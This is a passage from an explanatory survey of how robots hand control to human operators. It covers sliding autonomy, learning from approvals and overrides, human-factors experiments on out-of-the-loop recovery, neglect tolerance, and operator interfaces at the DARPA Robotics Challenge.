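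- That video with a computer drawing of the beam and node, seen from above and from the front.
- That video with two more, from a camera on top of the Crane and from one outside the work area.
- All three videos and the drawing.

This gave 16 combinations of length and display. Each person tried four of them, six times each, which made 48 trials per combination. Nobody could answer before the replay finished, and the recorded time included the replay.

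People answered fastest when they saw 5–10 seconds of the Roving Eye's video along with the drawing. They took significantly longer with a still picture, although they could answer at once, so seeing the beam move must have saved more time than the replay took. They were significantly slower with 20 seconds of video than with 5 or 10, so the extra seconds took more time to watch than they saved. Adding the two other videos also slowed people down, while adding the drawing made no significant difference. Sellner and colleagues thought that people had to work to combine several videos and that the drawing took less effort to read, but they had no direct proof.

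By contrast, people identified the error most accurately after 20 seconds of replay and with all three videos. Three videos were significantly better than one, but adding the drawing made no significant difference. Ten seconds of replay was significantly better than a still picture, and 20 seconds was significantly better than 5, but 10 and 20 did not differ significantly.

*Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006), a conference paper on this research, reports that the fastest display was 5–10 seconds of one raw video and the most accurate was 10 seconds of three. These results differ only slightly from the journal paper's, which showed no significant difference between one video with and without the drawing, or between 10 and 20 seconds. Ten seconds seems a sensible default, with the number of videos depending on how serious a mistake would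 be.

The experiment did not measure the time lost to wrong diagnoses, because each trial ended when the person chose a diagnosis. Suppose a simpler display saves 10 seconds per diagnosis but raises the share of wrong diagnoses from 10 to 20 per cent. If each wrong diagnosis leads to two minutes of useless repair work, the extra mistakes add an average of 12 seconds per diagnosis, which is more than the display saves.

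The task was also easier than a real call in one respect, because people chose from seven errors they had already seen. A real operator may face an error that no one anticipated, and then has to decide what to do about it. But she would also have more experience than the people in the study and might need less of the replay, so Sellner and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with experts. They also planned to use the measured times in the robots' model of the operator, so that the expected-time rule would include the time she needs to understand the problem.

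### Asking a question and keeping the task

Sometimes a robot needs only information. In 2003 Fong, Thorpe and Baur published a system based on collaborative control, in which the robot and the operator hold a dialogue. As Sellner and colleagues describe it, the robot can ask for help working out where it is or what a sensor reading means, and the operator can ask the robot questions too. The robot always carries out the task itself.

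This avoids much of the trouble with handovers. The operator only has to understand a dark patch to tell the robot whether it is a hole or a shadow. The robot's record of its own actions also stays correct, because nobody else has moved it. Asking a question can also save time. Suppose that after the first failed docking in the worked example, the operator can spend 20 seconds telling the robot which way the beam is tilted, which raises its chance of success on the second attempt from 0.4 to 0.8. The expected time is then 20 + 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (120 + 150) = 122 seconds, less than the 150 seconds she would need to do the docking herself.

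An answer doesn't help if the robot can't act on it, for instance when freeing a beam takes a movement it has no skill for. In Syndicate, by contrast, the operator could take over but could not just give advice. Simmons and colleagues planned to let her tell the robots to use a different node or build the left side first, and then leave the work to them.

### Learning from approvals and overrides

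Sellner and colleagues' software learned how fast people were. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues later had a robot learn what people would allow it to do, in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). They gave the robot four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the second, the robot asks for approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the highest it acts alone.

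The robot chooses its action and level of autonomy together to reach its goal with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for using a person's help. It uses approvals, refusals and overrides to learn how people are likely to respond in each situation. It must get a person's permission before trying a level that its current rules forbid, which Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

They tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that had to use crossings and doors on a campus. The doors were blue, green or red, but the colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot could learn which doors it was allowed to open only from people's responses. On its first trip along a fixed route, it asked for approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions. By trip 25 this had fallen to 12.5 per cent, and it did half of its actions under supervision. By trip 150 it no longer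 asked for approval; it did 87.5 per cent of its actions alone and left the rest to a person.

The robot needed about 275 responses to get there, most of them early on. When its start and destination changed at random, it needed about 375 responses and several hundred trips to choose the best level almost everywhere on the campus.

The robot learns which level works best with a particular supervisor, which may differ from the level it could handle safely. Basich and colleagues note that a supervisor who misunderstands the robot's abilities can keep it at a lower level than it could handle. They also describe a robot that can push doors open but not pull them. If it can't tell push doors from pull doors, a supervisor's consistent answers will appear random, and it may end up asking more often than necessary. An overconfident supervisor could instead teach it to stop asking too soon.

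A robot that asks for help must also be able to wait safely for the answer. In a second problem, a self-driving car had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. It could ask for approval before pulling out, but once in the lane it couldn't stop and wait for an answer, so a person had to be ready to override it or drive it. A software agent has a milder form of this difficulty when its user doesn't answer.

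### Construction robots in 2026

At Carnegie Mellon, assembly generally became more reliable as people did more of the work. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for construction work in good conditions. Their experiment used a two-armed robot to drill holes in a concrete plate, place brackets and fasten screws.

Ten novices controlled it through a virtual-reality headset, either by full teleoperation or with shared control. When they shared the drilling, the person chose the target, brought the drill near it and withdrew the drill afterwards, while the robot aligned it and made the hole. In the automatic mode the robot followed a fixed program. Each figure below comes from 100 trials:

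| Task | Teleoperation | Shared control | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

The automatic mode was also the fastest, taking 15 seconds for a successful hole, compared with 39 with shared control and 93 by teleoperation. The operators' experience probably explains much of the contrast with Carnegie Mellon's success rates. These operators had a short briefing, 20 minutes to get used to the headset and three practice trials per task, while the Carnegie Mellon operators had helped to build their system. The laboratory's good lighting and carefully calibrated cameras also suited the automatic mode.

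In a separate series of drilling trials, Chen and colleagues gave the person one more part of the job at a time. The robot and person succeeded in 92 per cent of trials when the person only chose the target, and in 88 per cent when the person also made the rough approach. When the person took over the fine alignment as well, the success rate fell to 72 per cent and the average tilt of the drill rose from 3 to 12 degrees. The person always took over the parts in the same order, so the trials don't isolate the effect of each one, but they suggest that novices should leave the precise alignment to the robot.

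Shared control overtook the automatic mode as the researchers made the target harder to see. With a quarter of the view blocked, the automatic mode still did better, at 91 per cent against 81 for shared control. With half blocked, the automatic mode fell to 56 per cent and shared control to 77. With three quarters blocked, the figures were 33 and 73. A person could work out where the target was, correct the robot's position or have it try again, while the program could not adapt.

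Shared control also took less effort from the operators than teleoperation. Their average workload score for drilling fell from 61.7 to 32.9, roughly the same proportion as at Carnegie Mellon. They could take over from the robot by squeezing a button on the controller, and the software still enforced its limits on speed and force. The robot could also return control to them when its sensor readings failed certain checks, but it did not compare how long it and the operator would each take.

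A rule like Sellner and colleagues' might do better than either mode alone. Suppose that, with half the view blocked, the robot tries automatically and calls the operator only if it fails. If her chance of success is still 77 per cent, the combined rate is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.77, or about 90 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not test this. It would work only if the robot detected its failures and left the wall fit for a second attempt, and both are difficult in drilling. The study counted any measurable hole as a success if the drill did not jam, trigger a safety stop or run out of time. A robot using that standard would not have called the operator about the holes that the automatic mode completed under changing coloured lights, though they were on average 33 millimetres from their targets.

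## Experiments on operators who retake control from automation

The Carnegie Mellon robots called their operator when she could probably finish a task sooner than they could, but she had to spend part of her time working out what had gone wrong. Human-factors researchers study this delay in laboratories. They make an automatic system fail while people are supervising it, then measure how well those people recover. Few of these experiments involve robots, but taking over a robot arm poses much the same problem as taking over a navigation system.

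### Why watching is poor preparation

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make decisions. When the system failed, slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. People who had kept more control before the failure lost less awareness.

Endsley and Kiris considered several causes. People who trust a system check it less, and their attention fades when nothing happens for a long time. Automation also changes the feedback they get. An operator steering an arm with a hand controller can feel a part sticking, while a supervisor may see only "in progress" on a screen.

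The results pointed mainly to another cause, a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses the order in which an arm unloads parts must notice which parts block others, while a supervisor can approve the same order from a list without noticing this. People also tend to remember what they worked out themselves better than what they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect.

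Supervisors may also misunderstand what the automation is doing. In a talk in 2000, Endsley cited an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, that angle is a descent of about 880 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as they expected. A person taking over therefore needs to know which mode the automation is in as well as where the machine is.

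### Measuring what an operator knows

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests people in the middle of a simulation. The experimenter freezes the task without warning, blanks the displays and asks about the situation at that moment. With a robot arm, the questions might be which part the gripper is holding, whether its grip is firm and where the arm will go next. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record.

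The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the method interrupts the work, and people may learn from the questions what to watch. It is also harder to use with a real robot, because the robot's own record may be wrong, so the experimenter needs an independent measurement to mark the answers.

Questionnaires that ask operators to rate their own awareness are easier to use, but an operator who has missed a fault doesn't know that she has missed it. Some researchers infer awareness from errors, such as following wrong advice or overlooking a fault that the automation failed to report. This makes it difficult to show that poor awareness causes errors, because the measure of awareness is already based on them.

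### Eighteen experiments on one scale

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber compared ten levels of automation in a dynamic control task. A year later, Kaber, Onal and Endsley varied the automation of a simulated telerobot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations.

Such experiments measure different things in different units, so their results are hard to combine. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them wrote with another colleague. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which increases when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes on later stages. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing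 an action and carrying it out. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation helps while everything works but makes failures worse, as a taller tree falls harder.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result. It treated two results as tied unless they differed significantly. It then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which can take account of ties:

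τ = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

Here P is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. A tau of 1 means that the result always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

Tau measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people recover equally well from failures of the lower two but significantly worse from a failure of the highest. In two of the three pairs, the higher degree of automation goes with worse recovery, and the third pair is tied, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82. Tau would be the same whether people took one extra second or one extra minute to recover from a failure of the highest degree, provided the difference was significant.

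The table below gives the values for the experiments above and the averages for the whole collection. A dash means that the meta-analysis had no value for that measure. The last column shows workload, where a negative value is better for the operator.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Recovery after failure | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris: navigation | – | −0.84 | −0.84 | 0 |
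| Endsley and Kaber: ten levels | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley: telerobot | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 | −0.78 |
| Li and colleagues: robot arm | 1 | – | −1 | −1 |
| Average of all available experiments | 0.51 | −0.34 | −0.29 | −0.24 |

The meta-analysis listed a robot-arm experiment as in preparation by the same four researchers who later published one, so the two are very probably the same experiment. In both robot experiments, more automation reduced both workload and awareness. In the ten-level experiment, more automation increased both, and the recovery score was close to zero. Ranking ten arrangements on one scale may have hidden differences between them, since two arrangements can automate different parts of a task.

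Across the collection, the benefit to routine performance is fairly clear, but the harm to recovery is less clear. Of the nine experiments that measured recovery, five found it was worse with more automation, one found it was better, and three found little or no relation. The average result was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.031), but a two-sided test, which would also allow for automation helping recovery, would give about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result for awareness only just passed the one-sided test, at 0.049. The meta-analysis described the trade-off as fairly conclusively confirmed, which seems too strong.

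Its most useful suggestion for designers is that operators may recover better when automation analyses information but leaves the choice of action to them. In six experiments, the automation chose the action in some conditions but not in others. The average tau for recovery was −0.90, much worse than in the whole collection, but only two of the six experiments supplied a value for recovery, so the evidence is weak. If the result holds, a robot that reports "the gripper is 17 millimetres too narrow for this handle" would leave its operator better prepared than one that also decides to try the other arm.

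Automation can still be the better choice even if it makes recovery from failures slower. Suppose a more automated arm saves 30 seconds on every task but adds 10 minutes to the recovery whenever it fails. It saves time overall if it fails less than once in 20 tasks.

### Nuclear operators and a failure to find the effect

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning worked with full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms, mostly at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. They had expected to see the out-of-the-loop problem there. In a 2018 set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalysed four earlier experiments and described their growing disillusionment.

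In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half of its reactor power, and operators helped when something failed. They had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant. The researchers used awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews to look for moments when an operator had lost track of what was happening. A process expert also pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. The researchers found 17 probable cases, which experts then examined one by one. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected did not occur.

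Another experiment, from 1998, raised doubts about the scale itself. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this classification by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often people replaced them by hand. Reasonable formulas gave such different answers that almost any classification was possible. This may be partly because each formula could reflect a different one of Dorais and colleagues' four meanings of "level of autonomy".

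The two remaining experiments, both from 2002, tested computerised procedures. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, according to one slide, but licensed operators according to a later table.

The second experiment seems to be the one Jamieson and Skraaning published in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews tested a plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of the procedure software. Awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear. But the crews' ratings fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.

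Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the procedure software never failed. A valve in the plant did, and the software was there to help the crew deal with such faults. Similarly, if a robot's gripper jams and its diagnostic display correctly identifies the fault, the experiment tests whether the display helps. To test whether people have come to depend on the display, the experimenter has to make it give a wrong diagnosis or none at all.

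They also objected to the awareness measure, in which crews judged how important different plant readings were in the current situation. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Under SAGAT, the operator would have had to state its position. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this criticism, and replied that scores on the measure had changed with the scenario in another experiment. That result shows that the measure picks up something, but not necessarily knowledge of the plant's current state.

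Wickens and colleagues added that the study had too few crews to show convincingly that an effect was absent, that it did not measure routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the crews' ratings. They concluded that the effect's relevance to complex work was still unresolved. Their conclusion seems fair. The nuclear experiment gives a reason to doubt that automation always reduces awareness, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the automation itself broke down.

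### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and another used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed to four experiments with military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. Three of these measured awareness, and none showed a drop as automation increased.

Training could explain this. A student with an hour's practice may have to work out how a simulated plant behaves while diagnosing the failure, whereas a licensed operator already knows and has colleagues to ask. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the effect, but it included only three experiments with experts, so it could easily have missed a difference.

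Jamieson and Skraaning went further, arguing that simple and complex systems are so fundamentally different that results from one can't predict behaviour in the other. If this were true, experiments on simple systems would be almost useless to designers. More plausibly, some results carry over and others don't.

Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also used a complex control task, because most earlier research relied on simple ones. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even in disrupted phases, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. A medium level still provided much of the benefit, possibly at a lower cost. However, disruption isn't the same as a failure of the automation, so this result has the same limitation as the nuclear one.

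In other ways, laboratory experiments may understate the problem. Participants know they are being watched and may guess that something will fail during the session. An hour in a simulator also can't reproduce months of mostly routine operation, like those that led the engineers in NASA's water test to stop checking their software closely.

Robot experiments provide little evidence about where supervisors look during that time, so the nearest evidence comes from driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings, with some studies recording many more glances away from the road when the automation was on. Drivers have much less time to react than most robot operators, so these studies are a poor guide to how long a robot takeover should take.

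### Finding out where the robot is

Someone taking over a fixed arm at least knows where its base is, but the operator of a mobile robot may also have lost track of where it is, which way it is facing and what is just outside the camera's view. Suppose a search robot in a collapsed building has turned its camera 90 degrees to the left to inspect a gap. The operator takes over, sees a clear passage in the picture and pushes the joystick forward. The robot drives in the direction its wheels are facing and may hit a wall.

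Here the operator's view is accurate, but it doesn't show how the camera is turned relative to the wheels. An arrow showing the direction of travel would correct this mistake, but she would still need a map or a wider view to know whether the robot could turn round.

Jetter, Raule and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, point out that remote operators contend with limited bandwidth, poor sensor data, signal delays and complicated interfaces. In earlier work, members of the group found that adding visual cues to the operator's view helped people judge a robot's position relative to nearby objects. More cues also made the view more complex, so adding them does not always help.

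A 2025 proposal by Jetter and colleagues would let each operator switch between flat screens, augmented reality and virtual reality, and let the robot suggest which to use when it asks for help. An operator guiding an arm between rocks might want a three-dimensional view, while one resetting a motor needs only a control panel. The proposal also considers the rest of the team, because an operator in a virtual-reality headset may lose touch with colleagues in the same room. The researchers have not yet measured whether switching displays would speed up a takeover, and the switch itself could take time.

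### Looking after several robots

Operators often stop watching one robot to look after another. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Crandall and Goodrich, describes the effect with a "neglect curve", a graph of a robot's effectiveness against how long its operator has ignored it. A teleoperated robot can be very effective, but it stops being useful almost as soon as the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot does less but keeps working when ignored. A robot following waypoints, which the operator marks on a map, works well until it reaches the last one. A robot's neglect tolerance is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls too far.

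Crandall and Goodrich compared neglect with a signal delay. When an operator turns to another robot, the first one has to wait for its next command, as if the command were travelling from far away. Methods that help with delays, such as sending waypoints instead of joystick movements, therefore also help with neglect.

The researchers built several levels of autonomy for their own robots from one steering program, which added up eight votes on which way to go. One vote was the main command, and the other seven came from sonar sensors facing roughly the same way. A sensor voted against its direction if it detected something within 40 inches, and for it if the way was clear beyond 65 inches. The main command came from a joystick in the teleoperated mode and from icons on a map in the waypoint mode. In the autonomous mode, it always pointed straight ahead.

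Changing the mode therefore changed only the source of one vote. The robot avoided obstacles in the same way in every mode, so the operator did not have to find out how it would react to them when she took over. A separate check rejected any direction that would soon take the robot outside the area its sonar showed to be clear.

In an invented example of how neglect tolerance limits team size, a search robot covers 10 square metres a minute when teleoperated, 8 with waypoints and 3 on its own. The operator visits the robots in turn and takes 20 seconds to set waypoints for each one. The robot stands still during that time, then works for 60 seconds before it needs more waypoints.

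| Team | Time per visit | Area searched per minute |
|---|---|---|
| One teleoperated robot | Continuous | 10 m² |
| Four autonomous robots | None | 12 m² |
| Four waypoint robots | 20 s | 24 m² |
| Four waypoint robots | 30 s | 16 m² |
| Three waypoint robots | 30 s | 16 m² |

In the last two rows, the operator needs 10 extra seconds per visit to work out where the robot is and what it has already searched. This reduces the output of four robots by a third. The fourth robot then adds nothing to the team's total, because the other three lose as much output waiting for her as it produces. Better displays could increase the team's output here without improving the robots.

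The robots wait longer if one of them gets stuck. Suppose the operator has three robots and spends three minutes freeing one. The other two run out of waypoints within a minute and stand still for at least two minutes each, leaving at least 32 square metres unsearched. If they switched to searching on their own, they could cover at least 12 of those square metres. But the operator would then have to find out where they had gone, so the switch might not be worth it for a short interruption.

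Crandall and Goodrich presented the curve as a way to think about design and did not measure it. In a related paper with the same title, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) planned a test in which people would drive a robot round the top floor of a building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens. They would use the amount of arithmetic people completed to measure how much they had neglected the robot. Goodrich and McLain used arithmetic in a similar way in a larger maze experiment, published in 2007.

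### Remedies with measured support

Alerting the operator is one of the better-supported remedies in work with robots, since alerts helped people respond to stuck robots in the maze experiment. An alert doesn't explain the fault, but Carnegie Mellon's short replays helped people understand what had gone wrong.

The meta-analysis supports keeping the person involved in choosing actions, though most of its evidence comes from tasks other than robotics. This involvement worsens routine performance somewhat and takes up the time that automation was supposed to save. Breakpoints like those the 3T group proposed would take less of the operator's time, but approving an action without thinking is unlikely to help, because it doesn't make her work out the next action.

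Training could also include practice with failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that experiencing a failure during training affected how people later worked with automation. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so their participants may have recovered less well than people who had practised. A trainer could make a robot arm miss a grasp or report a false success, then let the operator find the error.

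The evidence on displays that explain the automation is mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when the automation controlled individual plant components. A further experiment did not find the same benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures. A robot's sequencer also carries out procedures, so a designer can't assume that a display like the TaskBoard's checklist will prepare an operator to take over. A designer could test this by making the sequencer fail during a task and timing the recovery with and without the checklist.

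## The DARPA Robotics Challenge: operators working with humanoid robots

Most takeover experiments use simulators. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US Defense Department's research agency, let researchers watch many teams do the same physical tasks with remote robots, many of them humanoid. Teams competed in Trials in 2013 and Finals in 2015. According to Boston Engineering (2022), which led the evaluation team DARPA selected, some of the tasks drew on experience with robots sent into the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

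### Eight tasks over a poor connection

At the Finals, 23 teams competed over two days, with an hour for each run. The robot had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a drill, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point. The surprise task involved a lever on the first day and an electrical plug on the second, and teams learned which only the day before. They had practised the other tasks on replicas. If a robot fell but could continue, its team lost ten minutes.

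The operators worked out of sight of the robots, so they depended on the data link, which DARPA restricted during some tasks to imitate a disaster site. Camera pictures and laser scans then arrived less often, but a slow line rated at 9600 baud, or roughly 9,600 bits a second, was meant to stay open throughout. A 50-kilobyte picture would take about 42 seconds to send on such a line, while 30 joint angles of 16 bits each would take a twentieth of a second. An operator could therefore follow the robot's posture almost continuously while looking at an old picture of its surroundings.

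### Turning a valve

One of the most successful teams came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Its robot was an Atlas, a two-legged humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. The institute's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes the interface the team developed for the Trials. The evaluators watched the team turn the valve at the Finals.

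The operator starts by finding the valve in a camera picture and in a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of laser measurements. The edges of the valve are hard to make out because, when the laser beam hits both the rim and the wall behind it, the sensor returns a distance somewhere between the two. The rim then seems to trail off towards the wall. IHMC coloured the points by distance to help the operator judge how thick the rim was.

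She then places a computer model of the valve in the scene and moves it until it lines up with the picture. In terms of the three layers, this corrects the sequencer's record of the world. The model includes points that guide the robot's movements. These points move with the model, so she doesn't have to specify each position separately.

Next she selects a ready-made turning action, which gives the sequencer a task. The software plans a path for the arm, and she can watch from several angles as a simulated robot follows it. If the simulated hand misses the rim, she can move the valve model or drag the hand to a better place. Dragging the hand sets a new target for the skill layer, which calculates the joint angles. When the path looks right, she approves it and the real arm moves. If no path works, she can set individual joint angles herself. She is still working at the skill layer, but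 leaves less of the work to the software.

Boston Engineering sorted the teams' methods of manipulation into three "levels of effort", which correspond to starting a ready-made action, moving the hand and setting individual joints. For walking, an operator could similarly mark a destination, steer in a direction or place each footstep.

The software kept the Atlas robots balanced whichever method the operator used, so even someone setting joint angles was not controlling the whole robot by hand. But the robots had almost no autonomy at the top layer. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues point out in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that no robot could have carried out an instruction like "turn valve 204" by finding the valve on a map and choosing a suitable method. Most had only one plan for each task, and people did the work that the planner does in 3T.

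### Working from an old picture

Once the valve model was in place, IHMC could turn the valve with very few new pictures. Joint angles sent over the slow line kept the simulated robot's posture up to date, and the software planned the hand's movements relative to the model.

This works only as long as the robot's estimate of its own position is right. Suppose the robot shifts its feet and ends up five centimetres to the left of where its software places it. The operator's screen still shows the hand closing round the rim, but the real hand misses it. The evaluators saw some robots go through the motions of grasping with the valve beside the hand. This resembles the context registration problem, except that here the robot's own movement has made the record wrong, and the operator's display shows the same wrong record.

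Some teams showed the operator two simulated robots at once, one in the robot's current posture and one as it stood when the last picture or scan arrived. By comparing them, the operator could see how far the robot had moved since then, but she could not see a slip that the joint sensors had missed. She needed a new picture to detect that, or a check by the robot's hand, like the one the TaskBoard's gripper made.

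### Training, previews and balance

DARPA had designed the restricted link to favour teams with more autonomous robots, but the evaluators found little correlation between autonomy and performance. Some successful teams adapted their methods to the restrictions, and others ignored them.

Previewing a movement in simulation seems to have mattered more. It was the only interface technique the evaluators compared across teams that had a statistically significant effect. Highly trained teams that used previews were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams without these advantages. This figure doesn't separate the effect of previews from that of training, and a team with months to practise probably also had months to build a good simulator.

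Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, also credit displays that combine several kinds of sensor data in one adjustable view. Such displays make sense for a humanoid, because the operator can look around an obstacle without moving a robot that might fall. But only one of the 20 teams in the study lacked such a display, so there was little basis for comparison. The stronger claim, that several such views are better than one, rests on comparing teams that also differed in many other ways.

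The number of operators had no clear effect. The evaluators recommended either having fewer operators or giving each one a separate function, so that whoever was in control knew the situation. Yet Team NimbRo came fourth, and The Robot Report counted nine people controlling its robot at different stages of the course. MIT's robot, which was very autonomous and let operators simply point to a lever, came seventh.

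The evaluators also built a model from their study of the Trials (Yanco et al., 2015) and used it to predict teams' scores in the Finals. Its predictions were within one point of the real score for 71 per cent of teams, compared with 45 per cent for the teams' own predictions and 31 per cent expected from random guesses. The evaluators also weighed factors such as stability and training, so the result doesn't show how much the interfaces alone contributed.

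Balance made a large difference. Seven robots could stand on wheels, tracks or several limbs without active balancing in at least one posture, while the others had to keep adjusting to stay upright.

| Measure | Stable robots | Robots that had to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at the door | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Time for the valve, compared with the average | 50% | 122% |
| Falls per attempt, moving around | 2.4% | 10.3% |
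| Falls per attempt, using the arms | 0% | 6.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant. Stable robots took four of the top five places, although two other stable robots scored nothing. Stable robots were also easier to control, since operators could drive them like ordinary wheeled robots instead of placing footsteps. Part of their advantage may have come from these simpler commands.

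How often a robot falls also affects how much checking is worthwhile. If an operator spends an extra 20 seconds per attempt checking planned movements, and each fall carries a ten-minute penalty, checking saves time overall only if it lowers the chance of falling by more than 20/600, or 3.3 percentage points. For a robot that falls in 10.3 per cent of attempts, it has to prevent only about a third of the falls. For one that falls in 2.4 per cent, it would waste time even if it prevented every fall. An approval point that suits a walking robot may just slow down a wheeled one, at least if a fall causes no damage.

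### Operator errors and robot failures

Atkeson and colleagues, who had competed in the Finals, asked other teams what had gone wrong. Each of the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The time limit seems to have contributed. Atkeson and colleagues found no robot that fell because it was moving too fast, but working quickly caused problems for the operators.

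Robots also failed without any help from their operators:

- **Perception.** The robot of the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain.
- **Software.** A programming error that extensive testing had missed helped to cause a fall by IHMC's robot on the stairs.
- **Hardware.** Motors in the forearms of Atlas robots overheated and shut down.
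- **Small changes in the task.** KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

From these reports, Atkeson and colleagues concluded that better interaction between people and robots was the most cost-effective way to improve performance. The reports show that operator errors were common, even among the best teams. But the reports were voluntary, and nobody compared the cost of improving an interface with the cost of, say, better motors. The leading teams also attempted more tasks, which gave their operators more chances to make mistakes.

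Operator errors can be hard to separate from faults in the interface. Boston Engineering listed the main causes of poor performance under headings for the operator, the robot, the interaction between them, and the software and communications. It listed missing a step when changing the robot's state under both the operator and the interaction. An operator who forgets to switch from walking to standing before she moves an arm has made a mistake, but the software could have blocked the arm command until she switched. The evaluators did not count the incidents under each heading, so the data don't show how much of the poor performance was the operators' fault.

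Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, designed its software to catch both kinds of error. *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) describes safety features that detected a likely failure, stopped the robot and let a remote supervisor step in. The main warning came from the "capture point", roughly the place where a robot would have to step to come to rest. The software adjusted this point for outside forces, such as the push of a drill against a wall. When the robot nearly pushed itself over during the drill task, the capture point moved towards the edge of the area supported by its feet, and the software froze the robot. The operator then manually moved it back to a safe posture.

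This system-initiative handover has an important advantage over most of those in the laboratory experiments because the robot stops first, which gives the operator time to understand the problem. Freezing works less well in the middle of a step, when the robot may have only one foot on the ground. In a rehearsal, the robot's protective head cage caught on a door frame. The software detected the sideways force before the next step and kept both feet down.

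WPI-CMU was the only Atlas team whose robot did not fall at the Finals. Boston Engineering credits cameras at the robot's knees, which let the operator compare each footstep with the plan. The team had also decided to go slowly and aim for points instead of speed, and its first run finished about 30 seconds before the time limit. Either the cameras or this strategy could explain why the robot did not fall.

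The robots were less well prepared for losing contact. CHIMP, a robot from another Carnegie Mellon team, lost its connection while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues thought the robot could easily have stopped by itself. WPI-CMU's robot lost contact before the stairs, where the team expected a full connection, and stood there for at least six minutes. NASA's water engineers had dealt with a similar problem by having the skill layer put the equipment into a safe state when commands stopped arriving. A robot halfway up a staircase has no safe state as obvious as braking is for a car.

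### Designing each step for two

IHMC came second at the Finals, completing all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Its researchers had a method for dividing work between people and robots, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues called coactive design. For each step of a task, the designers list who can do it and who can help, then work out what each party must be able to see (observability), predict (predictability) and direct (directability) for that help to succeed.

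An illustrative entry for one step, gripping the rim of the valve, might look like this:

| Who does it | Who helps, and how | What the operator must see | What she must be able to predict | What she must be able to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | The operator places the valve model and checks the grip | How well the model fits the scan, how old the scan is, and whether the hand has closed on anything | The path of the hand | The model's position; a stop |
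| The operator, by moving the simulated hand | The robot calculates the joint angles and keeps its balance | How close each joint is to its limit | Whether the arm can reach the chosen position | The hand's position, or a single joint |

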